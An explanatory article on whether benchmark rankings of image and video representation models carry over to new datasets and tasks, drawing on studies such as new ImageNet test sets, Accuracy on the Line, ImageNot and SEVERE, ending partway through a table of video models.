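# Do benchmark rankings predict how learned representations generalise?

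## What is being ranked, and what a ranking would have to predict

Representation learning is the branch of machine learning in which researchers train a model once on a large body of data and then reuse its representation on other problems. A representation is the set of internal features, typically a list of several hundred numbers or more, that the trained model computes from an input such as a photograph or a video clip. Two photographs of bicycles may differ in almost every pixel, but a good representation gives them similar numbers, so a very simple program can tell bicycles from horses after a few examples of each.

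Laboratories release many such models, and researchers rank them by score on each of a few shared tests, mainly ImageNet for images and Kinetics-400 and UCF-101 for videos of human actions. Many people who choose a top-ranked model want to use it on other data, such as medical or surveillance video, often with few labels. The ranking helps them only if it also holds on that data.

### Making and reusing a representation

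Pre-training is the first, large-scale training that produces the representation. A neural network starts with random weights, the adjustable numbers that determine its output. A training program feeds it inputs, measures how far the output is from a goal, shifts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this many times. In supervised pre-training, people set the goal by labelling the data. If an annotator has labelled a clip "archery", the network should output "archery". Self-supervised learning takes the goal from the data itself, which matters for video because labelling it is slow and expensive.

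*SEVERE++* (Thoker, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) surveys ways of building such a goal for video. Contrastive methods take two altered versions of one clip, such as two different crops, and train the network to give them similar features and to give clips from other videos different ones. Masked video modelling hides most of a clip (90% in VideoMAE) and trains the network to reconstruct the hidden part. Older methods train the network on small puzzles, such as putting shuffled frames back in order. These tasks serve only to train the encoder, the part of the network that computes the features. Researchers discard the rest of the network afterwards.

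A "downstream" dataset or task is one on which someone later uses the encoder. A linear probe, also called linear evaluation, is the way to use it that needs the least computation. The researcher freezes all the encoder's weights, runs the downstream images through it, and trains only a linear classifier on the resulting features. For each class c, the classifier computes a score w_c · f + b_c, where f is the list of features and w_c and b_c are numbers it learns for that class. It then picks the class with the highest score. Because the classifier has so little to train, a linear probe scores well only if the representation already separates the classes.

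Fine-tuning also attaches a new classifier, but it then trains all the encoder's weights as well, starting from their pre-trained values. A fine-tuned score therefore measures how good a starting point the pre-training gave, rather than how well the untouched features separate the classes. The attentive probe is a middle option that keeps the encoder frozen but adds a small trainable layer that weights each part of the image or clip. *Self-Distillation of Hidden Layers for Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (2026) uses it alongside what it calls the "long-standing" linear probe. *MM-LeJEPA* (2026) reports linear probing, attentive probing and fine-tuning for models of sound and video. The choice affected the ranking, since with frozen features the MM-LeJEPA model came first in all six comparisons under the attentive probe but in four of the six under the linear one.

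### The standard benchmarks

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2026) describes a benchmark as having four parts: a learning problem, a dataset split into training and evaluation portions, a metric, and a public leaderboard. The leaderboard belongs on that list because ranking is much of what people use benchmarks for.

For images, the standard benchmark is the part of ImageNet used in an annual competition that began in 2010. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes a dataset of 1,000 classes, with about 1.2 million training images, 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images. Each image has a single label, even if it shows several things. The competition allowed for this by using top-5 scoring, which counts an answer as correct if the true label is among the model's five proposed classes. Papers on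 representations usually quote the stricter top-1 accuracy, which allows only one answer.

The winning top-5 error in the ImageNet classification contest fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 2.25% in 2017, according to the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), and the organisers then retired the classification track. Researchers still use the dataset to evaluate models. *Xray-Visual Models* (2026) presents 89.3% on an ImageNet linear probe as a new record, and *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (2026) trains linear classifiers on frozen ImageNet features to compare its encoders.

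Video researchers adopted the same idea. Kay, Carreira and colleagues (2017), in *The Kinetics Human Action Video Dataset*, collected 306,245 clips of about ten seconds, each from a different YouTube video, covering 400 human actions. They had in mind the practice of training a network on ImageNet and then using it for other tasks. Two older datasets, which they considered too small for training modern networks, became the downstream tests. One is UCF-101 (Soomro, Zamir and Shah, 2012, *UCF101*), which has 13,320 YouTube clips of 101 actions. The other is HMDB-51, which has 6,766 clips of 51 actions from films, YouTube and other websites.

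When Thoker, Doughty and colleagues (2022) wrote *How Severe is Benchmark-Sensitivity in Video Self-Supervised Learning?*, the standard protocol was to pre-train a model on Kinetics-400 without labels, fine-tune it on UCF-101 and HMDB-51 with labels, and compare accuracies. When it was published, their paper was the largest test of that protocol among the works discussed here. Newer work often fine-tunes on Kinetics-400 itself and on Something-Something-v2, a dataset of people handling objects. *Learning from Next-Frame Prediction* (2025) trains attentive probes on those two datasets, on ImageNet and on a dataset of 48 kinds of dive.

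The older protocol is an easy test of generality. Thoker and colleagues point out that Kinetics-400, UCF-101 and HMDB-51 mostly show one well-placed person in front of one camera, and that many actions occur in both the pre-training and the downstream data. Label overlap is the share of downstream categories that also occur in the pre-training dataset. Computing it takes some judgement because the same action can have different names, such as "head massage" in UCF-101 and "massaging person's head" in Kinetics-400. UCF-101 also has limited variety, since its clips come from only about 2,500 videos. Kay and colleagues mention seven clips of the same person brushing their hair.

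### Four ways in which the downstream problem can differ

The 2022 study by Thoker and colleagues varies four things, and the same four apply to images.

A dataset's domain is its look, setting and viewpoint. Something-Something-v2, for example, consists of crowdsourced first-person videos, with classes such as moving something to the left and moving something to the right. A model that recognises swimming by the water can't use the background in the same way to recognise these classes. A difference like this between the data used to train or rank a model and the data it is later applied to is a distribution shift.

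Researchers can reduce the number of labelled samples and keep everything else the same. UCF-101 has 9,537 training clips in its usual split. Thoker and colleagues also fine-tuned on 1,000 of them, about ten per action, and repeatedly doubled the number up to the full set. Image researchers do something similar on ImageNet. The main probe in *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* uses 50 images per class, while the full training set has more than a thousand for most classes.

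Action granularity is how finely the categories divide up what people do. The distinction between kayaking and playing the cello is coarse. FineGym, a dataset of gymnastics competitions, has a subset of only 15 kinds of circle around the uneven bars, where a model must distinguish a forward giant circle from a backward one. ImageNet mixes coarse and fine categories, since 120 of its 1,000 classes are breeds of dog.

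Finally, the task can change, so that the model no longer names a category. In repetition counting, it receives a clip of a repeated action, such as push-ups, and must output the number of repetitions. The score is an average error, so lower is better. The clips come from UCF-101, so the domain stays the same.

In practice the four are hard to separate. Something-Something-v2 differs from UCF-101 in viewpoint, but also in size, with 168,913 training clips and 174 classes. If two models swap ranks between those datasets, we can't tell from the swap alone which difference caused it.

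### Three things that a ranking may order

People speak of ranking "models", but the word covers three different objects, and an experiment has to pick one.

A benchmark may rank training recipes, each of which is an architecture and a procedure for training it, without any particular weights. To compare recipes on a new dataset, researchers train each one from scratch on that dataset. Freiesleben and Zezulka discuss an example in which Salaudeen and Hardt trained six well-known algorithms from the history of ImageNet on ImageNot, a dataset built as an alternative to ImageNet. The result is relevant to someone who has a large dataset and wants to know which method to use on it.

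A ranking may instead compare models with fixed weights. Recht and colleagues, whose work Freiesleben and Zezulka also discuss, collected new images using ImageNet's original method and ran existing classifiers on them with no further training. This test is relevant to someone who deploys a finished classifier on new photographs. It requires the new data to have the same classes as the old.

A ranking may instead compare pre-trained weights that researchers adapt to each dataset separately, with a probe or by fine-tuning. Users of general-purpose representations nearly always need to do this. Thoker and colleagues compared nine self-supervised video models that shared the same convolutional network and pre-training dataset, and fine-tuned each one separately for every downstream problem.

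Evidence about one of these may not apply to another. Training from scratch on a new dataset keeps nothing from the weights learned on the first, whereas adaptation starts from those weights. Six recipes could therefore keep exactly the same order on a new dataset while nine sets of Kinetics weights changed order on gymnastics, without any contradiction. Likewise, the order of finished classifiers on new photographs of the same 1,000 classes is weak evidence of which would be the best starting point for counting push-ups, because adapting a model to that task begins by discarding its old classification layer. Much of the apparent disagreement in this literature is between studies that ranked different things.

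### A fall in scores and a change of order

A model usually scores lower on harder data, but the ranking of models can stay the same. Models can also transfer well on average and still change places in the ranking. *A Short Note about Kinetics-600* (2018) reports that models pre-trained on Kinetics generalised well to smaller video datasets. This result concerns how useful the pre-training is, and doesn't establish whether the best model on one dataset is the best on the next.

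The table illustrates the difference with five invented models. It gives their accuracy in per cent on a benchmark and on two downstream datasets, P and Q, with the rank in brackets.

| Model | Benchmark | Dataset P | Dataset Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 92 (1) | 41 (1) | 58 (3) |
| B | 90 (2) | 38 (2) | 63 (1) |
| C | 87 (3) | 33 (3) | 60 (2) |
| D | 85 (4) | 30 (4) | 49 (5) |
| E | 81 (5) | 22 (5) | 52 (4) |

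On P, average accuracy falls from 87% to about 33%, but the ranking stays the same. On Q, accuracy falls only to about 56%, but the benchmark's winner drops to third.

Two statistics put a number on such agreement. *Some Notes on the Similarity of Priority Vectors* (2022) defines both for rankings without ties. Spearman's rho starts from d, the difference between a model's two ranks, and adds up the squares over all n models:

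ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

The rank differences between the benchmark and Q, ignoring sign, are 2, 1, 1, 1 and 1. Their squares sum to 8, so ρ = 1 − 48/120 = 0.6. For P, every difference is zero, so ρ = 1. A complete reversal would give −1.

Kendall's tau looks at pairs of models instead. Let C be the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, and D the number that they put in opposite orders. With N = n(n − 1)/2 pairs in all,

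τ = (C − D) / N

Five models make ten pairs. The benchmark and Q order three of these pairs differently (A and B, A and C, D and E) and the other seven the same way, so τ = (7 − 3)/10 = 0.4. P orders all ten pairs the same way as the benchmark, so τ = 1.

Tau has the advantage of a plain reading. Without ties every pair falls into one group or the other, so C = N − D. Substituting this gives τ = (N − 2D)/N = 1 − 2D/N, and therefore

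D/N = (1 − τ)/2

The share of pairs that the two rankings put in a different order is (1 − τ)/2. For Q it is (1 − 0.4)/2 = 0.3, so someone who picks two of the five models at random and uses the benchmark to predict which is better on Q will be wrong three times in ten. At τ = 0 the share is one half, which is no better than chance. Rho can't be converted directly into a share of pairs. Because it squares the differences in rank, one model that falls many places affects it more than several that each fall one place. A rho of 0.6 and a tau of 0.4 can describe the same pair of rankings, so it would be a mistake to compare a rho from one study directly with a tau from another.

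If either ranking contains ties, C and D no longer add up to N, and (1 − τ)/2 counts each tied pair as half a disagreement. *Don't Pass@k* (2025), which ranks language models, gives the usual remedy, tau-b, a variant of τ with a smaller denominator to allow for ties. Near-ties are a more common problem. In the 2022 experiments by Thoker and colleagues, two methods reached 88.7% and 88.8% on UCF-101, with standard deviations of 0.1 and 0.3 points over three runs. A ranking still places one above the other, so a later change in their order would mean very little.

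Both statistics also give every position in the list equal weight. Swapping the two worst models lowers tau as much as swapping the two best, though only the second swap matters to someone who wants the best model. If they choose A for use on Q, they get 58% where B would have given 63%. Both statistics are also noisy for short lists. If the order on Q were random, five models would still produce a tau of 0.4 or more about a quarter of the time (29 of the 120 possible orders).

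### Three views

Researchers have reached three different conclusions about whether benchmark rankings carry over to new data and tasks. Freiesleben and Zezulka hold that ImageNet scores rank models reliably across a broad class of image-classification problems, even where the scores themselves drop sharply. Thoker and colleagues argued in 2022 that the standard video benchmarks are poor guides to how models perform when the domain, the samples, the actions or the task changes. A third view is that rankings disagree largely because models are adapted differently, and would agree more if every model first trained on the task in question. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) reports this for language models.

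## The case that rankings carry over even when scores fall

The view that rankings carry over rests on a handful of experiments from 2018 to 2024, nearly all on images. Moritz Hardt, who co-authored two of them, states it most plainly in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. Hardt writes that accuracy doesn't replicate from one dataset to another, even when the datasets are similar, but the order of the models largely does. So if one model gets 80% on ImageNet and another gets 75%, someone who tries both on their own photographs should expect different scores but expect the first model to still do better.

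### New test images for the old classes

By 2019 researchers had been tuning image classifiers against the same test images for about a decade. A researcher who tries fifty settings and keeps the one with the best test score has fitted the model slightly to those images. If enough people did this, newer models could rank higher without getting better at recognising objects.

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for ImageNet and for CIFAR-10, a dataset of 32-by-32-pixel images in ten classes, following the original procedures as closely as they could. For CIFAR-10, they took 2,000 images from Tiny Images, the larger collection from which the original was drawn. Two of the researchers labelled the images, a job paid students had done for the original. For ImageNet, they searched Flickr for pictures uploaded in about the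 same years as the originals. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, then viewed these pictures in grids of 48 and picked the ones that belonged to a given class.

At least ten workers saw each picture, and its selection frequency is the share of them who picked it. Recht and colleagues mixed original ImageNet images into the grids to measure their selection frequencies too. They then sampled ten new images per class to match those frequencies, which gave them 10,000 new test images.

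They ran existing classifiers on the new images without further training, and all did worse. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet. The table gives some of their ImageNet results, with each model's rank among the more than sixty they tested.

| Model | Original accuracy (%) | New accuracy (%) | Original rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet Large | 82.9 | 72.2 | 1 | 3 |
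| NASNet-A Large | 82.5 | 72.2 | 4 | 1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3 | 67.0 | 21 | 21 |
| Inception v3 | 78.0 | 66.1 | 23 | 24 |
| DenseNet-161 | 77.1 | 65.3 | 30 | 30 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2 | 61.9 | 43 | 44 |
| AlexNet | 56.5 | 44.0 | 64 | 64 |

The old winner came third but scored 72.2%, the same as the new winner, so anyone who had trusted the old ranking lost nothing measurable. With 10,000 test images, sampling error is at most about one point either way, which is far too small to explain an 11-point drop but could easily explain two adjacent models swapping ranks.

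A straight line describes the ImageNet results well:

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

For CIFAR-10 the slope is steeper, at 1.69. Both slopes are above 1, so gaps between models tended to widen on the new images. On ImageNet, a ten-point lead became a lead of about eleven. If later models had led because they fit the old test images, their lead should have shrunk. Recht and colleagues concede that they can't rule out from their data overfitting that lowers every model's accuracy on new images by the same amount, but that wouldn't change the ranking.

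Recht and colleagues suspected that the scores fell because of how the images were chosen, so they built two more ImageNet test sets from the same pool. On a set made of the ten images per class that workers had picked most often, the models scored 2.1 points higher on average than on the original. On a set sampled from images that at least 70% of workers had picked, they scored 3.2 points lower, compared with 11.8 points lower on the matched set. All three sets contain correctly labelled Flickr photographs, yet the gap of about 14 points between the easiest and the hardest is as wide as the range of accuracy among nearly all the convolutional networks they tested that came after AlexNet (2012). On each set, a straight line fitted the relationship between the models' original and new scores well.

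Part of the 11.8-point drop was a statistical artefact. In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) measured the selection frequencies again, corrected for a bias in the matching, and could account for all but about 3.6 points. This strengthens the case for caring about order more than score, because a subtle flaw in how one team sampled its images changed the measured drop by about eight points.

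### Why falling scores can leave the order alone

Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so a line drawn through raw accuracies can't continue for ever. Recht and colleagues found a better fit after a probit transformation, which stretches the scale near both ends. If a is a model's accuracy, its probit is z = Φ⁻¹(a), where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution (the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1) that lies below z. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, and 97.7% becomes about 2. On this scale the relation between the old and new test sets is

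z_new = u · z_old + v

Suppose that u is positive and every model lies exactly on the line. A model with a higher z_old then also has a higher z_new, and since Φ always rises, it has a higher new accuracy as well. The value of v makes no difference to this. It can be very negative, and drag every score down, without a single pair of models changing places. (A ranking doesn't even need a line, since any rising curve would preserve it.)

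Recht and colleagues offer a toy model of how such a line might come about. Give each image a difficulty t and each classifier a skill s, and let the classifier get the image right with probability Φ(s − t). If the difficulties in a test set follow a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation σ, averaging over the images gives

z = (s − m) / √(σ² + 1)

A second test set has its own mean and spread, but the classifier's skill s stays the same. Solving the first equation for s and substituting it into the second gives the line, with

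u = √(σ₁² + 1) / √(σ₂² + 1) and v = (m₁ − m₂) / √(σ₂² + 1)

The slope u is a ratio of positive numbers, so the order of the classifiers can't change in this model. Suppose two test sets have the same spread, so that u = 1, and the second is harder, with v = −0.4. A classifier with 80% accuracy on the first set has z = 0.84, which falls to 0.44 on the second, or 67%. One with 90% has z = 1.28, which falls to 0.88, or 81%. The better classifier's lead grows from 10 points to 14, which is the same pattern as the slopes above 1 in the real data.

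Recht and colleagues don't present this as the true explanation, and its main assumption is strong. It assumes that all classifiers share a single scale of difficulty, so an image that is hard for one is hard for all. If one model struggles with unusual viewpoints and another with cluttered backgrounds, a single number can't describe the skill of either, and a dataset full of unusual viewpoints could reverse their ranking.

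### Where the line appears and where it doesn't

ImageNet's new test set was a mild change, since it used the same website, classes and annotator instructions as the original. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) looked for the same pattern under larger changes. They trained each of more than 3,000 models on one data source, then tested it on held-out data from that source and on data from a shifted source, again without adapting it to the second. The models ranged from nearest-neighbour classifiers, which copy the label of the most similar training image, to large transformers.

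Earlier theory gave little reason to expect a line. The standard bounds only limit how much accuracy can change, based on some measure of distance between the two datasets. If that distance is 0.2, a classifier with 75% accuracy on the first dataset could have anywhere from 55% to 95% on the second, and two classifiers could end up in either order. Miller and colleagues found that models did fall close to a line on many pairs of datasets. Changing a model's size, training it for longer or giving it more data from the original source moved it along that line.

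They report the quality of each fit as R², the share of the variation in the shifted scores (on the probit scale) that the line explains. R² can be roughly converted into the share of pairs of models that change order. If the rescaled scores follow a two-dimensional normal distribution with correlation r = √R², the expected share is arccos(r)/π. The last column of the table applies this formula to the reported fits. Real collections of models aren't normally distributed, so these are estimates rather than counts.

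| Original data | Shifted data | R² | Pairs expected to change order |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Recht and colleagues' new ImageNet images | 0.996 | 2% |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10 (same ten classes, images from ImageNet) | 0.991 | 3% |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Satellite images, 2016–2018, worst region | 0.984 | 4% |
| Wildlife cameras, models pre-trained on ImageNet | Cameras in new places | 0.881 | 11% |
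| Wildlife cameras, models trained from scratch | Cameras in new places | 0.536 | 24% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 with random pixel noise | 0.44 | 27% |

Even when the fit looks respectable on a scatter plot, one pair of models in four can be ranked in the wrong order. Even the 2% in the top row is an average over all pairs, most of which are far apart and easy to order, so choosing between the best three models is harder.

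On one dataset, Camelyon17, Miller and colleagues found no useful linear relationship between accuracy on the original data and accuracy on the shifted data. The dataset consists of microscope images of lymph-node tissue from several hospitals, and the classifier must decide whether each patch contains tumour. The shifted data comes from a hospital not in the training set, with its own staining and scanning methods. Models with 95% accuracy on the original hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% on the new one. The variation remained large even after averaging ten training runs of each model. This result matters for using rankings in medical imaging because a new hospital is one of the most ordinary changes in that setting.

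Miller and colleagues also proved that a line must appear in one simple setting, and the proof gives some idea of when to expect trouble. Let two classes of data form round clouds centred at μ and −μ, with noise of size σ. A linear classifier with weights θ then has a probit accuracy of z = θ·μ / (σ‖θ‖). Now shift the data by moving the centre to aμ + bΔ, where Δ is a random direction of length 1, and by changing the noise to cσ. The new probit accuracy is

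z_new = (a/c) · z + (b/cσ) · (θ·Δ / ‖θ‖)

The first term is a line with positive slope. The second depends on how closely the classifier's weights align with the random direction. In d dimensions this alignment is typically about 1/√d, or 0.003 for 100,000 dimensions, so the second term has little effect and all the classifiers stay close to the line.

The argument fails if the alignment is more than chance. Models pre-trained on other data may already have learned something about Δ, and can then lie above the line that other models follow. The argument also fails if the noise changes shape as well as size. Miller and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, where ordinary random noise gave the R² of 0.44 in the table. Noise with the same correlations between pixels as real CIFAR-10 images raised R² to 0.93.

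Later work suggests that the linear correlation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy is less general than it seemed. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) showed that noisy data and irrelevant features can make the correlation negative. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found coherent subsets of shifted test sets on which the correlation does not hold, although it does for the pooled data.

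### Models that sit above the line

A fitted line also gives a way to say that a model copes with a shift better than its benchmark score would suggest. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, call this effective robustness. Let b(x) be the accuracy that the line predicts on the shifted data for a model with accuracy x on the standard test set. Then

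effective robustness = actual shifted accuracy − b(standard accuracy)

Taori and colleagues illustrate the need for effective robustness with two imaginary models. Model A scores 80% on the standard test and 75% after the shift, while model B scores 90% and 76%. B is still ahead, but it has lost 14 points and A only 5. Taori and colleagues fit b, which predicts accuracy after the shift from standard accuracy, on a rescaled axis, but the simpler line that Recht and colleagues found for ImageNet is enough for this example. For A it predicts 1.11 × 80 − 20.2 = 68.6%, so A's effective robustness is 75 − 68.6 = 6.4 points. For B it predicts 1.11 × 90 − 20.2 = 79.7%, so B's is 76 − 79.7 = −3.7 points.

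The lower-ranked model overtakes only if its advantage in effective robustness is larger than the gap that the line predicts. In the example, the line predicts that B will beat A by 79.7 − 68.6 = 11.1 points. A's advantage in effective robustness is 10.1 points (6.4 + 3.7), so B stays one point ahead.

Among real models in 2020, advantages of that size were rare. Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models, many of them designed to be robust. On shifts to newly collected images, most gained little or nothing beyond what their standard accuracy predicted. The main exceptions had trained on much more data. Among models above 76% ImageNet accuracy, the largest gains beyond the prediction were about 2.1 points for a network trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes instead of 1,000, and 1.5 points for networks trained on a billion Instagram pictures. But one network trained on 300 million images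 did slightly worse than predicted.

With a slope of 1.11, an advantage of 2.1 points is enough to overtake any model that leads by less than 1.9 points on ImageNet. That lead is small compared with the 26 points between AlexNet and PNASNet, but the top four models in Recht and colleagues' list were within half a point of one another. So the ranking is most reliable for models that learned from the same data and are far apart in accuracy.

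Miller and colleagues found that networks pre-trained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 or satellite images fell on the same line as networks trained from scratch. On the wildlife camera images, the pre-trained networks formed a separate line, and weight decay (a penalty on large weights during fine-tuning) also affected where they fell. When two groups of models follow different lines, the benchmark can order models correctly within each group but misorder models from different groups.

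### LAIONet and ImageNot

All of these tests kept the classes and the trained classifiers fixed. Hardt and two collaborators moved further from ImageNet, first by changing how the images were chosen and then by changing nearly everything.

Shirali and Hardt (2023), in *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION*, rebuilt ImageNet from LAION-400M, a collection of 400 million captioned images from the web. Without looking at the images, they kept those whose captions contained the name of an ImageNet class and were close in meaning to that class's definition, as measured by a language encoder. The resulting dataset, LAIONet, has 822,000 images in 915 of the 1,000 classes.

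ImageNet models lost between 5 and 12 points on LAIONet. They lost another 5 to 10 when Shirali and Hardt weighted each class by how often it occurs in LAIONet, instead of counting all classes equally. The images themselves don't seem to be harder. CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images to text and needs no training on ImageNet's labels, had scores that differed by only 2% between the two datasets.

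In almost two-thirds of the classes, LAIONet's images resemble one another significantly less than ImageNet's do, and the models did worst in the more varied classes. Shirali and Hardt attribute ImageNet's lower variety to its annotators. People who see a picture before deciding whether it shows a "teapot" tend to keep typical teapots, whereas selecting images by caption also keeps odd-looking ones. The new ImageNet test sets from Recht and colleagues support this account, since the versions with lower selection frequencies were closer to LAIONet. LAIONet is less useful as evidence about rankings, though, because the models' losses ranged from 5 to 12 points, and a spread that wide could easily reorder closely matched models.

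Salaudeen and Hardt (2024), in *ImageNot*, asked whether the same inventions would have won if the field had spent the 2010s competing on a different dataset. To find out, they built a dataset that matches ImageNet in size but differs from it in almost every other way.

They searched the captions of LAION-5B, a collection of 5.8 billion images, for nouns from WordNet, a dictionary that arranges words in a tree of meanings. They removed everything that overlapped with an ImageNet class, along with classes that had too few images or contained unsafe material. They then kept 1,000 classes whose captions fitted the dictionary definition well, with 1,000 images each. They measured the fit with RoBERTa, a language model trained only on text, so that information about ImageNet could not influence the selection. The classes are an arbitrary mixture that includes "cleats" and "batter". No human checked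 the labels, and many are wrong. A network trained to tell the new dataset's images from ImageNet's was right 97% of the time.

Salaudeen and Hardt then trained nine architectures from scratch on this new dataset, and took their ImageNet ranking from publicly released versions. (Freiesleben and Zezulka mention six in their account of the experiment.) The ImageNet ranking, from best to worst, is EfficientNet V2, ConvNeXt, Vision Transformer, ResNet, Inception v3, DenseNet, MobileNet v3, VGG and AlexNet. Since Salaudeen and Hardt knew this ranking, they might have tuned a model until it ranked where they expected. To prevent this, they fixed the number of tuning runs per model in advance, and widened the search only if some model failed to train at all.

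The models ranked in the same order on ImageNot as on ImageNet. A random order would have had a 1 in 362,880 chance of matching. Relative gains matched as well. Salaudeen and Hardt divided each model's accuracy by AlexNet's on the same dataset, and plotting the ratios for one dataset against those for the other gave a line with a slope of 1.01 and a correlation of 0.99. For example, EfficientNet is about 1.5 times as accurate as AlexNet on both datasets, with 85% against 57% on ImageNet and about 60% against about 40% on ImageNot.

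A dataset with many wrong labels can still rank models correctly. Suppose that a share e of the test labels is wrong, and that the errors are random and unrelated to the models' own mistakes. With 1,000 classes, a model almost never matches a wrong label by accident, so a model with true accuracy a gets a measured accuracy of about (1 − e)·a. Every score shrinks by the same factor, so the order and ratios stay the same. The lowest and highest scores fit this pattern, since 70% of 57 is about 40 and 70% of 85 is about 60. This doesn't prove that 30% of the new dataset's labels are wrong, because its images are also more varied than ImageNet's and the models had to learn from its noisy labels, which could also have lowered the scores. The calculation also depends on the errors being random. If captions tended to confuse two classes in the same way that one type of model does, that type of model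 would gain an unfair advantage.

The nine architectures were also easy to order in one respect, because Salaudeen and Hardt chose them as milestones and some are many points apart. The order was less certain among models with similar scores. When Salaudeen and Hardt trained the same architectures from scratch on CIFAR-10, the error bars of most of the best models overlapped, although the order held on average.

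### From recipes to transferred representations

ImageNot is the most striking evidence that rankings carry over, but it concerns training recipes. In the main comparison, each architecture started from random weights and was trained only on a million ImageNot images. No ImageNet weights were used, so the experiment offers little guidance to someone who wants to download a pre-trained encoder and use it on 2,000 labelled photographs.

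A smaller experiment in the same paper shows that two datasets that rank recipes identically can produce representations of quite different quality. Salaudeen and Hardt fine-tuned ImageNet-trained and ImageNot-trained weights on CIFAR-10. Benchmark accuracy correlated with fine-tuned accuracy at 0.95 for the ImageNet weights and 0.83 for the ImageNot weights. With the features frozen, the ImageNet weights did notably better.

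The most direct evidence on transferred representations is older. In *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, Kornblith, Shlens and Le (2018) adapted 16 convolutional networks, with ImageNet accuracies from 71.6% to 80.8%, to 12 other image datasets. The datasets covered food, birds, cars, aircraft, flowers, pets, textures, scenes and general objects, and each had 2,040 to 75,750 training images. For each network, they trained a linear classifier on frozen features, fine-tuned the whole network, and trained the same architecture from scratch. They then correlated ImageNet accuracy with average accuracy over the 12 datasets on a logit scale, which stretches the ends of the accuracy range much as the probit does.

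| How the network was used | Correlation | Spearman's rho |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen features, all networks retrained with the same settings | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Fine-tuned | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Trained from scratch on each dataset | 0.55 | 0.59 |
| Frozen features, publicly released weights | 0.37 | 0.48 |

The top two rows are the best support for using ImageNet to choose a representation. With a rho of 0.99 over 16 networks, the two rankings can differ by only a few swaps between neighbours. Averaging over 12 datasets accounts for some of this agreement, because a network's bad luck on aircraft may be offset by good luck on flowers. The order can differ on a single dataset. For example, Inception v4 was third on ImageNet but did best on both cars and aircraft.

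Those two fine-grained datasets were also exceptions in that pre-training on ImageNet barely helped. Inception v4 reached 93.3% on Stanford Cars after fine-tuning and 92.7% from scratch, and 89.0% and 88.8% on aircraft. ImageNet contains more pictures of cars than Stanford Cars, but it sorts them into only 10 broad types, whereas Stanford Cars has 196 classes by make, model and year. Better architectures still scored higher on these datasets. Kornblith and colleagues concluded that the architectures generalise well and the features less so, which fits ImageNot's result six years later.

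Training from scratch gave a weaker correlation, and dataset size explains much of this. The correlation was 0.86 on the larger datasets but only 0.29 on the seven with fewer than 10,000 images, too low to distinguish from chance. ImageNot has a million images, so its perfect agreement doesn't show that rankings carry over to small datasets, even rankings of recipes.

The bottom row of the table is the biggest problem for anyone who picks models from a leaderboard. Kornblith and colleagues first tried weights other researchers had released, and found no significant relation between ImageNet accuracy and the quality of the frozen features. Of these networks, ResNet-152 transferred best but ranked only sixth on ImageNet, about six points behind the leader.

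Kornblith and colleagues traced the problem to a few training choices, most of them meant to raise ImageNet accuracy. One is label smoothing, which trains a network to assign slightly less than full probability to the correct class. Another is dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. These choices changed ImageNet accuracy by less than one point, but their combined effect on frozen features was about as large as the difference between the best and worst of the 16 networks. The correlation rose to 0.99 only after every network was retrained with the same settings. Fine-tuning was much less sensitive to these choices, presumably because it can repair the features they had damaged.

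All 16 networks were convolutional and learned from ImageNet's labels on the same 1.2 million training images. Today's encoders differ in architecture, training goal and data all at once, and on several real-world image datasets tested since, higher ImageNet accuracy hasn't consistently brought better results. The correlation of 0.99 came from an experiment that held most of these factors fixed, and the 0.37 came from the weights available for download.

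## The case that rankings do not carry over: nine video models under four changes

Video researchers also work mostly from downloaded weights. In 2022 Thoker and colleagues tested such weights from nine self-supervised video models, running more than 500 experiments on seven datasets and six tasks. The rankings agreed far less than they had in the image experiments.

Thoker and colleagues call these models the state of the art of their time in *SEVERE++*, their 2025 follow-up, and describe how the field has since moved to transformers. The experiment is still worth examining in detail because it held the network and the pre-training data fixed and changed the downstream problem in many ways.

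### One network, nine sets of weights

All nine models use R(2+1)D-18, an 18-layer convolutional network that processes space and time in separate steps, and all learned from Kinetics-400 without its labels. They differ mainly in their pre-training objective. The table lists them in order of fine-tuned accuracy on UCF-101 and also gives their accuracy on HMDB-51, the other standard test of the time.

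| Method | Pre-training goal | UCF-101 (%) | HMDB-51 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDT | Match a clip to its sound, and tell different moments of a video apart | 91.3 | 64.8 |
| TCLR | Contrastive, with other moments of the same video counted as different clips | 90.8 | 60.6 |
| CtP | Follow a patch of image as it moves through the clip | 90.1 | 63.2 |
| AVID-CMA | Match a clip to its sound, then to similar clips | 88.8 | 58.7 |
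| RSPNet | Compare playback speeds, plus a contrastive goal | 88.7 | 59.2 |
| Pretext-Contrast | Guess how a clip has been altered, plus a contrastive goal | 87.7 | 58.4 |
| SeLaVi | Sort videos into groups by picture and sound | 85.2 | 54.2 |
| VideoMoCo | Contrastive, with the most informative frames removed | 84.9 | 58.0 |
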